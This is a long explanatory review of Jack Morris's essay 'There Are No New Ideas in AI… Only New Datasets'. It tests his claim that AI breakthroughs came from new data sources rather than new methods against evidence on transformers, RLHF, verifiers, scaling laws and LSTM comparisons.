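# Jack Morris's essay "There Are No New Ideas in AI… Only New Datasets"

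## What the essay argues

AI researcher Jack Morris published "There Are No New Ideas in AI… Only New Datasets" on his Substack newsletter, Token for Token, on 9 April 2025. He identifies four big advances behind today's language models and argues that each came from a new source of training data, while the methods were decades old. He concludes that the next big advance will also come from new data.

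Morris completed a doctorate at Cornell University in 2025, according to his AI Engineer speaker profile, *Jack Morris*, and he studies what information language models store and reveal. In *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023) reconstructed text from embeddings, the lists of numbers that search systems use to represent documents. They recovered 92% of 32-token passages exactly (a token is a word or part of one). In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) estimated that GPT-style models can store about 3.6 bits of information per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model).

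On 30 June the user bilsbie (2025) posted a link to the essay on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, where it received 490 points and 289 comments. One commenter objected that research on models was yielding new results every month. Another, writing for the company Axon, agreed that data quality mattered more than tweaks to architecture. Two days later Morris defended the thesis on a Latent Space podcast episode, *Information Theory for Language Models* (2025). The magazine Freethink also reprinted the essay as *There are no new ideas in AI — only new datasets*.

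### Some background

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with millions or billions of parameters. Training adjusts those parameters in small steps to improve the model's outputs. The network's architecture is the set of calculations it performs and their order. Nearly all current language models use an architecture called the transformer. The older LSTM, a type of recurrent neural network (RNN), processes text one token at a time. The state-space model (SSM) is a more recent alternative to the transformer. Compute is the amount of calculation that training takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs).

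In supervised learning, each training example comes with the right answer. For a photograph, the answer might be the label "cat", which a person had to supply. For text, the answer can be the next token, so ordinary web pages can serve as training material without anyone labeling them. The usual penalty is the cross-entropy, −log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave the right answer. If the model gave the correct next token a probability of one half, the penalty is 1 bit, and if it gave one eighth, the penalty is 3 bits. Training lowers the average penalty over the dataset.

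Reinforcement learning trains a model with scores, so it doesn't need right answers. The model produces an output, a person or program grades it, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Policy-gradient methods do this directly by adjusting the parameters to raise the probability of each output in proportion to its score.

Developers of language models use both. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a first stage, pretraining, in which developers feed a model enormous amounts of varied data, and a second, post-training, in which they refine it. Post-training often includes reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards answers that people prefer. It may also include reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which suits tasks such as mathematics and programming, where an answer is right or wrong. In RLVR, a program called a verifier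 scores outputs automatically. It might compare an answer with a known solution or run code to see whether it works.

### Four advances and four data sources

Morris begins with a disagreement in April 2025 over the pace of AI progress. AI was improving steadily, and some researchers had proposed a "Moore's Law for AI" based on the coding tasks that models could complete. Other people complained of a slowdown. The two largest recent models, Grok 3 and GPT-4.5, had improved only marginally on their predecessors, and language models had just scored 5% on a mathematics olympiad, though that figure was soon out of date.

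His way out is to separate two kinds of progress. One is a stream of small improvements, which research does supply. The other is the rare paradigm shift, a term he takes from Thomas Kuhn's book *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, as he explained to Latent Space. The essay is about where the shifts come from. Morris counts four of them, first listing the advances and later the data that each one opened up. Put side by side, the two lists look like this:

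| Advance | Landmarks | Method | Data source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep neural networks | AlexNet (2012) | Neural network, supervised learning | ImageNet, a database of labeled images |
| Transformer language models | The transformer (2017); BERT and GPT (2018) | Transformer, supervised learning | Text from the web |
| RLHF | InstructGPT (2022) | Reinforcement learning | Human ratings of text |
| Reasoning models | OpenAI's o1 (2024), then DeepSeek-R1 | Reinforcement learning | Verifiers, such as calculators and compilers |

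AlexNet, an image-recognition network trained on ImageNet's millions of pictures, won a competition in 2012. Google developed the transformer and used it to build BERT, while OpenAI used it to build the first GPT. A race to download and sort all the text on the web followed. InstructGPT, a version of GPT that OpenAI trained on people's judgments of its answers, led to chatbots. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer.

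Morris adds the last column, but the chronology is fairly standard. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* lists almost the same four landmarks, with deep learning at 2010 instead of 2012, after two earlier ones, neural networks in the 1950s and the multi-layer perceptron in 1967.

Verifiers, the final entry in that column, stretch the term "data source" a bit because they contain no examples, unlike ImageNet and the web, which are collections that somebody can download. The model writes its own attempts, the verifier only grades them, and the model learns from the graded attempts. Morris is more careful here than elsewhere. He writes that reasoning "seems to" let models learn from verifiers, and on the podcast he called this source "a little different" before adding that it still fits his framework.

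### The argument in four steps

Morris does not number his premises, but the argument comes apart cleanly:

1. The methods behind the four advances are decades old.
2. Each advance was the first large-scale use of a new data source.
3. Other methods would have served about as well, because a dataset limits what any method can learn from it.
4. Therefore the next advance will come from new data.

All three premises are open to dispute, and they do different jobs.

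On the first premise, Morris writes that it is "not crazy to argue" that every underlying mechanism existed in the 1990s, if not earlier. He traces training on cross-entropy to Claude Shannon's work in the 1940s, and the kind of reinforcement learning that language models use to the policy-gradient methods of 1992. The reinforcement learning ideas were certainly around by 1998, he notes, when Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto published the first edition of their textbook. So "method" here mostly means the learning rule. Morris classes the transformer, which dates from 2017, among "relatively simple neural network architectures", and a reader who counts architectures as ideas will find the premise much harder to accept.

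The second premise is limited to data used "at scale". Morris claims that the dates in the table mark the first time anyone trained a model on a source such as web text or human ratings in a big way, not the first time anyone did it at all. He says each first use is followed by a scramble, in which researchers gather whatever remains of the new source and look for tricks to get more out of it. Part of this scramble is curation, which means selecting, filtering and cleaning data from a source already in use. Morris counts curation as part of the steady stream of progress and holds that only opening a new source makes a paradigm shift.

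Morris's argument depends mostly on its third premise. The first two show only that old methods were combined with new data four times, which is compatible with the method having been the hard part. Morris himself says that AlexNet "unlocked" ImageNet and that transformers "unlocked" the web. His conclusion requires that many other methods could have done the same, because if only a few could, the choice of method mattered a great deal.

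He offers a thought experiment and a case. Without AlexNet, he suggests, some other architecture might have come along that could handle ImageNet. Without transformers, the field might have settled for LSTMs or SSMs and learned from the same web text. The case is a group of researchers who set out to build a model like BERT without a transformer. They spent about a year adjusting the architecture in hundreds of ways and ended up with an SSM that performed about as well as the original when they trained it on the same data. Morris calls this equivalence "really profound". It "hints", he writes, at an upper bound on what a model can learn from a given dataset; one sentence later the bound has become a "cold hard fact". (This is a limit on the data. The 3.6 bits per parameter in his own research is a separate limit, on the capacity of the model.)

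Others had reached similar views before Morris. James Betker, then at OpenAI, wrote after training many generative models that nearly all of them converge to the same point when trained on the same dataset with enough parameters and time. He concluded that a model's behavior depends on the dataset and "nothing else", and that architecture is only a means of delivering compute efficiently. Edge's short piece *Datasets Over Algorithms* hypothesizes that prioritizing good training datasets might bring breakthroughs ten times faster than working on algorithms alone.

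On the podcast, Morris took the third premise further. He said the real innovation of the second advance was pretraining on the whole web, and that "a very sophisticated RNN" could probably have produced ChatGPT. He argued similarly that the human ratings seem to be what mattered in RLHF, since a quite different method also works on them. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a later technique, learns from the same pairs of better and worse answers by a form of supervised learning, without the reinforcement learning that InstructGPT used. He was unsure whether an RNN could also have produced reasoning models.

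The fourth step is a forecast, in which Morris names video and robots as the most likely new sources of data. He extrapolates from four cases that he chose himself. In May 2025, Yuksel and Yilmazer reviewed fifteen years of AI history in *Data-Driven Breakthroughs and Future Directions in AI Infrastructure*, using a longer list of milestones, including the use of graphics chips for training in 2009 and the Go program AlphaGo in 2016. They too judged access to data to be the "primary catalyst" and expected the next breakthrough to come from larger and better data.

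### What Morris concedes

The title makes the essay sound more dismissive of research than it is. Near the start Morris says that research has produced a lot of progress, especially in making models cheaper, and he gives examples:

- FlashAttention, from Stanford researchers in 2022, is a better way for language models to use a chip's memory.
- Speculative decoding, from Google researchers in 2023, speeds up a finished model. A small, fast model drafts the next few tokens and the large one checks them together, which takes less time than producing them one by one.
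- Muon, from a loose group of online collaborators in 2024, is an optimizer, the rule that decides how to change the parameters after each batch of training examples. Morris thinks it may become the standard one.

Morris also lists DeepSeek-R1, the 2025 open model that matched the reasoning ability of closed ones. This is slightly odd, since he names it again among the landmarks of the fourth advance.

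None of this contradicts Morris's premises as he states them. FlashAttention and speculative decoding change the cost of running or training a model, but not what it could learn from its data. Muon is a less clear case, because a better optimizer reaches the same performance with less compute, and a lab can use the saved compute to train a larger model or train on more data. The podcast's host made roughly this point. He said researchers he had talked to would "somewhat disagree" with the thesis, because a gain in efficiency is worth as much as a lot of extra data that would be expensive to collect, and because the best models may well be the sum of hundreds of small improvements. Morris did not dispute this much; he agreed that better optimizers are hugely valuable, and he had already granted that RNNs improve more slowly than transformers as they grow.

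### A strong claim and a weaker one

The essay has two theses. The stronger one, in the title, is that new datasets explain the big advances in AI and new ideas do not. Morris comes close to asserting it when he writes that the next shift won't come from better reinforcement learning or "a fancy new type of neural net". The weaker one is that data matters more than researchers' choice of work suggests. It is implicit when he asks why 95% of people are working on new methods if data is the only thing that matters. He gives no source for the 95%, which reads like a figure of speech, but the weaker thesis is enough to support his complaint whatever the exact number.

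Yuksel and Yilmazer quote a rule of thumb that an AI system's capability is roughly the number of training samples multiplied by data efficiency, meaning how much the method learns from each sample. In these terms, the strong claim is that data efficiency hardly varies between serious methods, so only the number of samples is worth trying to increase. The weaker claim is that both factors matter, but the field has put too many of its people on data efficiency. Evidence that transformers learn far more than LSTMs from the same text would refute the strong claim but not the weaker one.

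Morris wavers between the stronger and weaker versions of the claim. He told the podcast that he was "sort of playing devil's advocate", and then that he believed it anyway. His later career suggests that he holds the weaker version. Engram (2026), the company he cofounded, announced in June 2026 that it had raised $98 million to train models on organizations' internal documents, about which general-purpose models have almost no information. The announcement also describes at length the new methods his cofounders invented for this training.

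## Are the methods old and the data new?

Morris's first two premises are mostly claims about dates, so they are easier to check than the third. He is right that the learning rules are old. His case is weaker for what researchers built on those rules, and three of his four data sources were in serious use before the landmarks he pairs them with.

### How old are the methods?

The two learning rules that Morris traces to the 1940s and 1992, supervised learning and policy gradients, are close relatives. Take a prompt *x* and a piece of text *y*, and write *p*(*y* | *x*) for the probability that the model gives to *y* after *x*. Each training step pushes the parameters in the direction that raises one of these quantities:

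- Supervised learning: log *p*(*y* | *x*), where *y* comes from the dataset.
- Policy gradient: *R* × log *p*(*y* | *x*), where *y* comes from the model itself and *R* is its score.

All four advances rely on these rules, though labs use newer versions. In *How to scale RL to 10^26 FLOPs*, Morris (July 2025) writes that o1 probably used PPO and that DeepSeek-R1 used GRPO. PPO dates from 2017 and GRPO from 2024, but both are recognizably based on the 1992 method.

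AlexNet is Morris's best example. It used convolutions (small filters applied across the whole image), backpropagation (the standard way to work out how each parameter affects the error) and a simple function called ReLU, none of which its developers invented. They built a deep network out of these parts and trained it on graphics chips, which made the computation practical. The correct label was missing from AlexNet's five best guesses for 15.3% of the test images. The runner-up's error rate was more than 10 percentage points higher. Both teams had ImageNet, so the gap can't be due to the dataset.

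The transformer is a much worse case for him. Its central operation is attention, which lets each token draw information directly from other tokens in the passage. The network computes three lists of numbers for every token: a query *q*, a key *k* and a value *v*. Token *i* then gives token *j* the weight

exp(*qᵢ*·*kⱼ* / √*d*) / Σₘ exp(*qᵢ*·*kₘ* / √*d*),

where *d* is the length of the lists *q* and *k*, and the sum runs over all the tokens that *i* may look at. The output for token *i* is the average of the values under these weights. In "the dog that chased the cats was tired", a transformer can link "was" straight to "dog". An LSTM has to carry "dog" along through every word in between, and it can't start on the last word until it has finished the others. During training, a transformer handles all the tokens of a passage at once, which is what graphics chips are good at. Moritz Hardt,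 writing for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, says that transformers took over because they were much easier to scale up than recurrent networks.

The transformer seems to be more than a detail added to an old idea. Researchers added attention to recurrent translation systems around 2014, and in 2017 a Google team introduced the transformer, which works without the recurrence. The closest thing to it from the 1990s is Jürgen Schmidhuber's "fast weight" networks, which contain a simplified form of the same calculation without the exponential weighting, but nobody had the whole design then. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress* ranks the transformer first among improvements to the learning algorithm, with perhaps another tenfold gain since 2018. In *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, the switch from LSTMs to transformers is one of two changes that together account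 for 91% of the efficiency gains extrapolated to 2025 levels of compute.

On RLHF, Morris has the date wrong. In the essay Freethink reprinted, he writes that OpenAI first proposed it, "to my knowledge", in the InstructGPT paper of 2022. Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind had published the method in 2017. They showed people pairs of short clips of simulated robots and Atari games and asked which behavior was better. They then trained a second network, the reward model, to predict the choices, and used its output as the score *R*. The reward model gives every behavior a number *r*, and the predicted chance that a person prefers A to B is

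1 / (1 + exp(−(*r*_A − *r*_B))).

If one answer scores 2 points higher than another, the predicted chance that a person will prefer it is 88%. OpenAI researchers tried the method on language models in 2019 and on summaries in 2020, so it was no longer new when InstructGPT made it famous.

The correction slightly supports Morris's argument, since the method existed years before the breakthrough. But it dates from 2017, not the 1990s, and the reward model solved a real problem. People can't score every attempt a model makes during training, so the reward model uses a limited number of ratings to produce as many scores as training needs.

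The preference formula, however, dates from 1952, when Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry used it to rank things by paired comparisons. Any method can be broken into pieces small enough to be old, which is a problem for the whole premise. One Hacker News commenter noted sarcastically that language models only multiply and add numbers, as the Babylonians did 4,000 years ago. Another, jschveibinz, argued seriously that every "new" idea comes from old ones. By that standard, neither AI nor any other field has new ideas, and nobody has a reason to prefer datasets.

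Morris also applies his standard unevenly, dating a method by its first appearance but a data source by its first use at scale. Most of his data sources are old too if they are dated by first appearance. Compilers date from the 1950s and the web from around 1990, and people have judged each other's writing for as long as writing has existed. If methods are dated by first use at scale, the transformer belongs to the late 2010s, and policy gradients for large language models are newer still. Either standard is defensible, but if he used the same one for methods and data, only ImageNet would clearly fit the pattern of old method and new data, because researchers built it just a few years before AlexNet.

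### How new was the data?

Google was using web text at scale long before the transformer. In 2005, according to Edge, its system for translating Arabic and Chinese used more than 1.8 trillion tokens from web and news pages. The two landmarks in Morris's second row, BERT and the first GPT, made little use of the web. In 2018, BERT learned from Wikipedia and a collection of unpublished books, about 3.3 billion words in all, and the first GPT used only the books. GPT-2 and GPT-3 fit his description better. In 2005 the field lacked a method that could use all that text for more than translation, and the hardware to run it.

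The 2005 figure comes from *Datasets Over Algorithms*, even though that piece is on Morris's side of the argument. Alexander Wissner-Gross wrote it for Edge in 2016, nine years before Morris's essay. For each of six famous results, Wissner-Gross worked out how long the key algorithm and the key dataset had been available.

| Breakthrough | Age of algorithm (years) | Age of dataset (years) |
|---|---|---|
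| Human-level speech recognition (1994) | 10 | 3 |
| IBM's chess computer Deep Blue (1997) | 14 | 6 |
| Google's Arabic and Chinese translation (2005) | 17 | 0 |
| IBM's *Jeopardy!* champion Watson (2011) | 20 | 1 |
| Google's image classifier GoogLeNet (2014) | 25 | 4 |
| DeepMind's Atari player (2015) | 23 | 2 |
| Average | 18 | 2.7 |

Breakthroughs followed datasets about six times faster than they followed algorithms, and Wissner-Gross suggests that datasets might therefore have been the limiting factor.

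Six cases that one person picked can't establish much, and the list leaves out old algorithms that were applied to a big new dataset and achieved little. The dating is also lopsided. Wissner-Gross describes most of the systems as using a "variant" of the algorithm whose age he gives, so GoogLeNet, a new design in 2014, counts as 25 years old. But he dates Watson's text collections by their latest update, which makes them one year old, although one of them, Project Gutenberg, started in 1971. Someone who took the newest version of each algorithm and the oldest version of each dataset could probably make the opposite case. And the Atari "dataset" is a set of more than fifty games for a program to play, which raises the same difficulty as Morris's verifiers.

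A better test is to swap the dataset and see how the methods perform. For image recognition, Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) did this in *ImageNot*. They built a dataset as large as ImageNet but as different from it as possible, using noisy material from the web, and trained the main ImageNet-era architectures on it from scratch. The architectures ranked in exactly the same order as on ImageNet. According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), the comparison covered six learning algorithms, and the gains from one to the next were similar on both datasets. Salaudeen and Hardt note that absolute accuracy, by contrast, typically drops sharply after even small changes to a dataset.

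This result has mixed implications for Morris's argument. ImageNet's particular pictures and labels were apparently not essential, since a messy substitute would have led researchers to the same architectures. But some architectures outperformed others on both datasets, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that data alone explains progress. The experiment doesn't test the effect of dataset size, because ImageNot is as large as ImageNet. Morris could still be right that researchers needed *some* collection of about a million labeled images before they could see which ideas were good.

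### Are verifiers a data source?

In the policy-gradient rule above, a reasoning model supplies *y* and the verifier supplies only *R*. Suppose a model gets a math problem right in one attempt out of ten. The verifier identifies the correct attempt, which nothing in the model's pretraining data does. In this sense a verifier is a source of new information, and it is reasonable to call it "data".

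It is a thin source, though. If a model succeeds with probability *p*, a pass/fail verdict carries on average

−*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*) bits.

A pass-or-fail reward gives the model at most 1 bit per attempt on average, when it succeeds half the time, and only 0.08 bits when it succeeds once in a hundred tries. On hard tasks a single attempt may run to more than a million tokens. The model then gets less than 1 bit per million tokens it writes, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, which puts the information gained per FLOP at something like a millionth of what pretraining provides. In pretraining the model learns from every token, and one surprising token can carry several bits. Bits differ in value, though, and learning that a long proof works is worth more than learning that a web page had "big" where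 the model expected "large".

Morris came to a similar view in July, three months after the first essay. He wrote that "we're getting limited new signal from the verifier itself" and that reinforcement learning with verifiers mostly elicits abilities the model already has. If so, the fourth row of his table hardly contains a new data source. Its breakthrough would be a new method for using what models had already learned from the web, which is the opposite of his thesis.

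He doesn't hold to this consistently. Earlier in the same essay, Morris says that reasoning models are "clearly learning something that they're not getting from pretraining". *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, by Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, also credits reinforcement learning with new capabilities, such as thinking before answering and acting as an agent. But even on this reading, the July essay is hard to reconcile with the fourth row. Morris describes the reasoning models of 2025 as products of small datasets, trained for a few hundred or a few thousand steps, compared with millions for pretraining. He also cites an experiment in which a model trained on thousands of attempts at a *single* problem came close to matching normal reasoning training. Such small datasets aren't what "used at scale" usually means, and if one problem is nearly enough, a large new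 supply of data can't have been the key.

Other parts of the July essay also fit badly with the April one. Morris now says that the cycle of discovery and scaling has happened "exactly once", with pretraining, and he describes the cycle as starting with a new learning paradigm, followed by a search for the right datasets. He lists as a core belief that web-scale text is the only data that has really worked, but he then proposes to go back to that text with a new method. The model would think before predicting the next stretch of a web page, and training would reward it when the prediction was good. In April he had written that the next shift would not come from an improvement to reinforcement learning. He can reconcile the two essays, because in April he also allowed for data that the field had not "properly harnessed yet", but this concedes a lot to the importance of methods, since they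 are how the field harnesses data.

Language models were not the first to learn from a verifier either. AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind published in 2017, started with the rules of Go and no human games, and played against itself millions of times. A search procedure chose the moves, the rules determined the winner, and the network learned to predict both. It then won all 100 games against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. The rules of Go checked its results as a compiler or an answer checker does for a reasoning model, so Morris's phrase "first time" is true only of language models.

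People disagree about whether AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go through self-play, supports the essay's argument. When someone on Hacker News called self-play an obvious counterexample, another user replied that it produces a huge amount of data. A commenter under *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress* counts AlphaGo Zero as purely algorithmic progress, because an improved algorithm generated the data.

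The same commenter argues that problems with checkable answers were useless for training reasoning models until somebody invented RLVR, so it is difficult to divide the credit between the problems and the method. This applies to all four rows. The rule of thumb that Yuksel and Yilmazer quote, samples times data efficiency, shows why. If either factor is zero, the product is zero, so neither can be credited with the result alone, just as a field's area can't be credited to its length or width alone.

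Even writers who agree with Morris find it hard to separate methods from data. The blog post *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) argues independently that much of what people call algorithmic progress in recent years came from data. It still names the switch to RLVR, along with the development of mid-training (an extra stage before post-training), as the main real algorithmic improvement, but adds that both are "vitally dependent upon the datasets". The usual statistics don't help much because "algorithmic progress" conventionally covers compute savings from both better algorithms and better data, as Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains.

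### What about compute?

Few named researchers have replied to the essay in public. The last eleven minutes of the Latent Space episode are about the thesis. One HEY World blogger, who had written about AI's development the day before, recommended the essay as a better account. Most of the argument took place on Hacker News, largely under pseudonyms, and the main objection there was that Morris had left out hardware.

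One commenter argued that if researchers had been given the transformer twenty years early, along with the datasets that OpenAI and Google later collected, they still could not have trained anything like a modern language model on the machines of the day. Another user, kevmo314, made a similar point on Hacker News about a way of training models with written critiques, saying that the algorithm was not new but "being able to do it in a reasonable amount of compute" was. Morris mentions compute only when he looks ahead. He expects Google to train on YouTube once models are efficient enough or computers "beefy enough". He doesn't apply the same condition to the past, although AlexNet depended on graphics chips.

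Growth in computing power also weakens the argument from Wissner-Gross's averages. Breakthroughs came an average of 18 years after the algorithms they used. If computing power doubles every two years, it grows by a factor of 2⁹, or 512, in that time. The averages therefore don't show whether a lack of data or slow chips delayed the breakthroughs.

Wissner-Gross pairs Deep Blue's victory over Garry Kasparov with a collection of 700,000 grandmaster games. In his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson," Richard Sutton, who cowrote the textbook that Morris cites, credits the same victory to massive search. He concludes that general methods that use more computation eventually beat methods with researchers' own knowledge of the problem built in.

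Morris cites Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson" in support, suggesting that "apathy to new ideas" may be its intended lesson. That reading is strained, because Sutton writes much more about computation than about data, and he does care which methods people choose. He favors search and learning because they keep improving as computers do. Econlib's *Learning the Bitter Lesson in 2026* likewise takes his subject to be "the scalability of methods". A researcher who followed Sutton's advice in 2017 might well have looked for an architecture that made better use of graphics chips, and the transformer was one. Sutton also uses self-play as an example, since it turns computation into training games. On his account, verifiers belong under compute at least as much as under data.

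Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, offers Morris better but still partial support. In a comment quoted by Willison (2024), he says that the GPT-3 paper made better algorithms "a bonus, not a necessity", at least for the time being. But he credits the change to bigger models and bigger computers and doesn't mention a new source of data. ImageNet was already available around 2011, yet Karpathy recalls that progress then felt limited mainly by algorithms, and that he would hardly have known what to do with a computer ten times as large.

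Compute is also only a partial explanation. Faster chips alone would have produced better image classifiers, but producing a chatbot also took text and human ratings. Morris asks why 95% of researchers work on new methods, and one Hacker News user answered, "Because new methods unlock access to new datasets."

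## Would other methods have done as well?

A dataset limits what a method can learn from it, as Morris's third premise says, but the limit depends on the method. LSTMs would have been a poor substitute for the transformer. Since 2019, though, better data seems to have contributed more than better ways of building and training transformers, at least in small models.

### The tie with BERT

Morris doesn't name the SSM that matched BERT, but his description fits BiGS, a model that Wang, Yan and colleagues (2022), in *Pretraining Without Attention*, built at Cornell, where Morris did his doctorate. Unlike attention, the SSM in BiGS uses fixed weights that depend only on how far apart two tokens are. The team trained several models of about 350 million parameters on the same text and tested them on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks. These are the average scores:

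| Model | 11 billion tokens | 29 billion tokens | 97 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT (transformer) | 83.3 | 84.8 | not trained |
| BiGS (SSM with gating) | 83.3 | 84.8 | 85.8 |
| Plain SSM | 77.2 | 79.8 | not trained |

The tie is real, and Morris is right to find it interesting, but it doesn't show the best that either model could do. BiGS kept improving with longer training, so neither model had reached a limit when they tied. The extra tokens may not have been new text either, since 97 billion tokens would amount to around twenty passes through a corpus the size of BERT's original one.

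The bottom row weakens Morris's argument more. The plain SSM learned from the same text and finished 5 or 6 points behind. It caught up only when the researchers added gating, which multiplies two streams of numbers together so that one scales the other. Gating made the transformer slightly worse. If the team adjusted its design hundreds of times, as Morris says, most of those designs presumably did not match BERT. A team trying to match BERT would have an obvious reason to stop once it succeeded.

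Even the tied models had learned somewhat different things. After 11 billion tokens, BiGS was better at judging whether sentences are grammatical (63.2 against 58.6), while BERT was better at judging whether one sentence follows from another (76.8 against 73.8). The plain SSM predicted missing words about as well as BiGS, despite scoring much lower on GLUE.

BiGS also came four years after BERT and used SSM techniques from 2020 and later. It shows that a newer method could replace the transformer, which gives little support to the view that new methods are unimportant.

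### How a dataset sets a floor

Morris's intuition about an upper bound does have a precise counterpart. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 transformers of different sizes on different amounts of text, and summarized the results in a formula:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

- *L* is the loss, the average cross-entropy on text the model hasn't seen. It uses natural logarithms here, so one unit is about 1.44 bits.
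- *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens.
- *E* is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited data, because nobody can predict text perfectly.
- *A* and α describe how the loss falls as the model grows, and *B* and β how it falls as the data grows.

The original team's fitting program stopped too early and got the constants slightly wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed most of the data from the colors of the points in a published chart and fitted it again. They got *E* = 1.8172, *A* = 482.01, α = 0.3478, *B* = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658. Putting those numbers into the formula gives these losses:

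| Parameters | 100 billion tokens | 1 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 2.37 | 2.26 |
| 10 billion | 2.17 | 2.06 |
| 100 billion | 2.09 | 1.97 |
| Unlimited | 2.01 | 1.90 |

With 100 billion tokens, no model of any size gets below a loss of 2.01, which is *E* plus the data term (1.82 + 0.20). A model with 100 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens beats an infinitely large model trained on 100 billion, so Morris is right that at some point only more data helps.

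In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) uses the same formula to estimate how much data a bigger model can save. He starts with a model that splits its compute optimally between size and data, makes it infinitely large, and cuts the data until the loss returns to its original value. He puts the saving at a factor of about 10. The algebra gives (1 + β/α)^(1/β), which is 8.5 with the original constants and 7.1 with the corrected ones.

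All of this assumes a fixed training method. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted *B* and β to transformers trained in one particular way, and a method that learned more from each token would have different constants and a lower floor. Only *E* is plausibly a property of the text alone.

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, measured how far the floor can move. They allowed themselves only 200 million tokens of web text but as much compute as they liked. With the standard recipe, models eventually got worse as they grew or reread the text, because they were memorizing it. The researchers then made three changes:

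1. They raised weight decay, a penalty that keeps parameters small, to as much as 30 times the usual level. Larger models were now always better, with a floor of 3.43.
2. They trained several models of 300 million parameters separately and averaged their predictions. As the number of models grew, the loss approached 3.34. Just three of them together beat the 3.43 that a single model could reach only at infinite size.
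3. They tuned the models to work well as a group, which lowered the floor to 3.27.

Using larger models and more of them together did better still, and matched the standard recipe with 5.17 times less data. The floors are extrapolations from small models, but repeat runs changed them by at most 0.02. The floor moved even though the text and the architecture stayed the same. Weight decay and averaging are old ideas, so Morris could cite the experiment to support "no new ideas", but not to support his premise that methods hardly matter.

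People are a more extreme case. Patel estimates that a person takes in about 200 million tokens of language by adulthood, while leading models train on tens or hundreds of trillions. He doesn't think evolution makes up the difference, because the human genome, at about 3 gigabytes, is far too small to hold a trained model's parameters. He doesn't think eyesight and hearing do either, because blind and deaf people are just as intelligent. The comparison is loose, but if it is even roughly right, there is a way to learn vastly more from each word than today's models do.

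### Would LSTMs have served?

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested how much worse off the field would have been with LSTMs instead of transformers. They trained both kinds of model at various sizes on the same web text and compared the compute each needed to reach the same loss. The LSTM's compute divided by the transformer's is the compute-equivalent gain. For example, a transformer needed roughly 10¹⁵ FLOPs to reach a loss of 5.3 and an LSTM needed 7.9 times as many, so the gain was 7.9.

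For a harder target, a loss of 4.4, the gain was 29. At the amount of compute in use in 2017, when the transformer appeared, the estimated gain is about 77. The transformer is therefore a scale-dependent improvement, meaning that its advantage over the LSTM grows with compute, because the two loss curves have different slopes. Ten times the compute removes about 19% of a transformer's avoidable loss (the part above *E*) but only 14% of an LSTM's.

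Extended to 2023 levels of compute, their reconstruction gives a total gain of 3,360 over the LSTM. It has three parts:

- The switch from LSTMs to early transformers contributed a factor of 352.
- A change in how developers divide compute between model size and data contributed 3.7. Until 2022 the standard advice was to spend most of any extra compute on a bigger model. Hoffmann and colleagues showed that data should grow just as fast.
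- Everything else they counted contributed about 2.6.

The first two account for 88% of the gain, measured in logarithms because the factors multiply. One is an architecture, the kind of thing Morris thinks could have been replaced. The other is a discovery about method whose practical lesson was to use more data, which may fit his argument.

The reconstruction extrapolates far beyond the experiments, whose transformers had between 1.6 and 29 million parameters. Its largest budget, 1.3 × 10²² FLOPs, is tens of thousands of times larger than those in the experiments. If the difference between the slopes is off by 25% either way, the total could be anywhere from 485 to 35,860. The LSTMs may also have been at a disadvantage, because researchers have spent years learning how to scale up transformers and hardly any time on LSTMs. The smaller gaps, 7.9 and 29, are much more reliable than the 352.

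A defender of Morris could say that LSTMs would eventually match transformers. The fits do suggest that the two have about the same *E*, so with unlimited compute and data they might reach the same loss. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute behind notable models grows 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, a factor of 77 is about three years of growth and a factor of 352 about four. On these numbers, a world without transformers would still have got chatbots, but it would have been several years behind, with the gap growing.

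Gundlach and colleagues tested only a plain LSTM, so their results don't count against modern SSMs or newer recurrent designs such as xLSTM. Morris may be right that a sophisticated enough RNN could have produced ChatGPT, but somebody would have had to invent that RNN.

### After the transformer

The result is different if the comparison starts after 2018. In September 2026 Patel and J. Han published an experiment that tested every combination of seven model recipes (architecture, optimizer and training settings) and seven public datasets, with one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025. The oldest recipe was GPT-2's and the newest was that of OLMo 2, an open model. They trained the combinations with up to 10¹⁹ FLOPs and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple choice.

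At the largest budget, six years of better data gave a compute-equivalent gain of 12.0, and six years of better recipes gave 3.7. If the two were independent, the gain from both together would be 12.0 × 3.7, or about 44. The measured gain from both was 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years.

Much of the gain therefore overlaps, and the credit depends on the order in which you hand it out. Switch to the 2025 data first and you get 12, after which the 2025 recipe adds only another 25%. Switch the recipe first and you get 3.7, after which the data adds a further factor of 4. Data wins either way. (Patel and Han call the two effects mostly independent, because adding them together explains 88% of the variation in benchmark scores. That can be true of scores without the compute savings multiplying neatly.)

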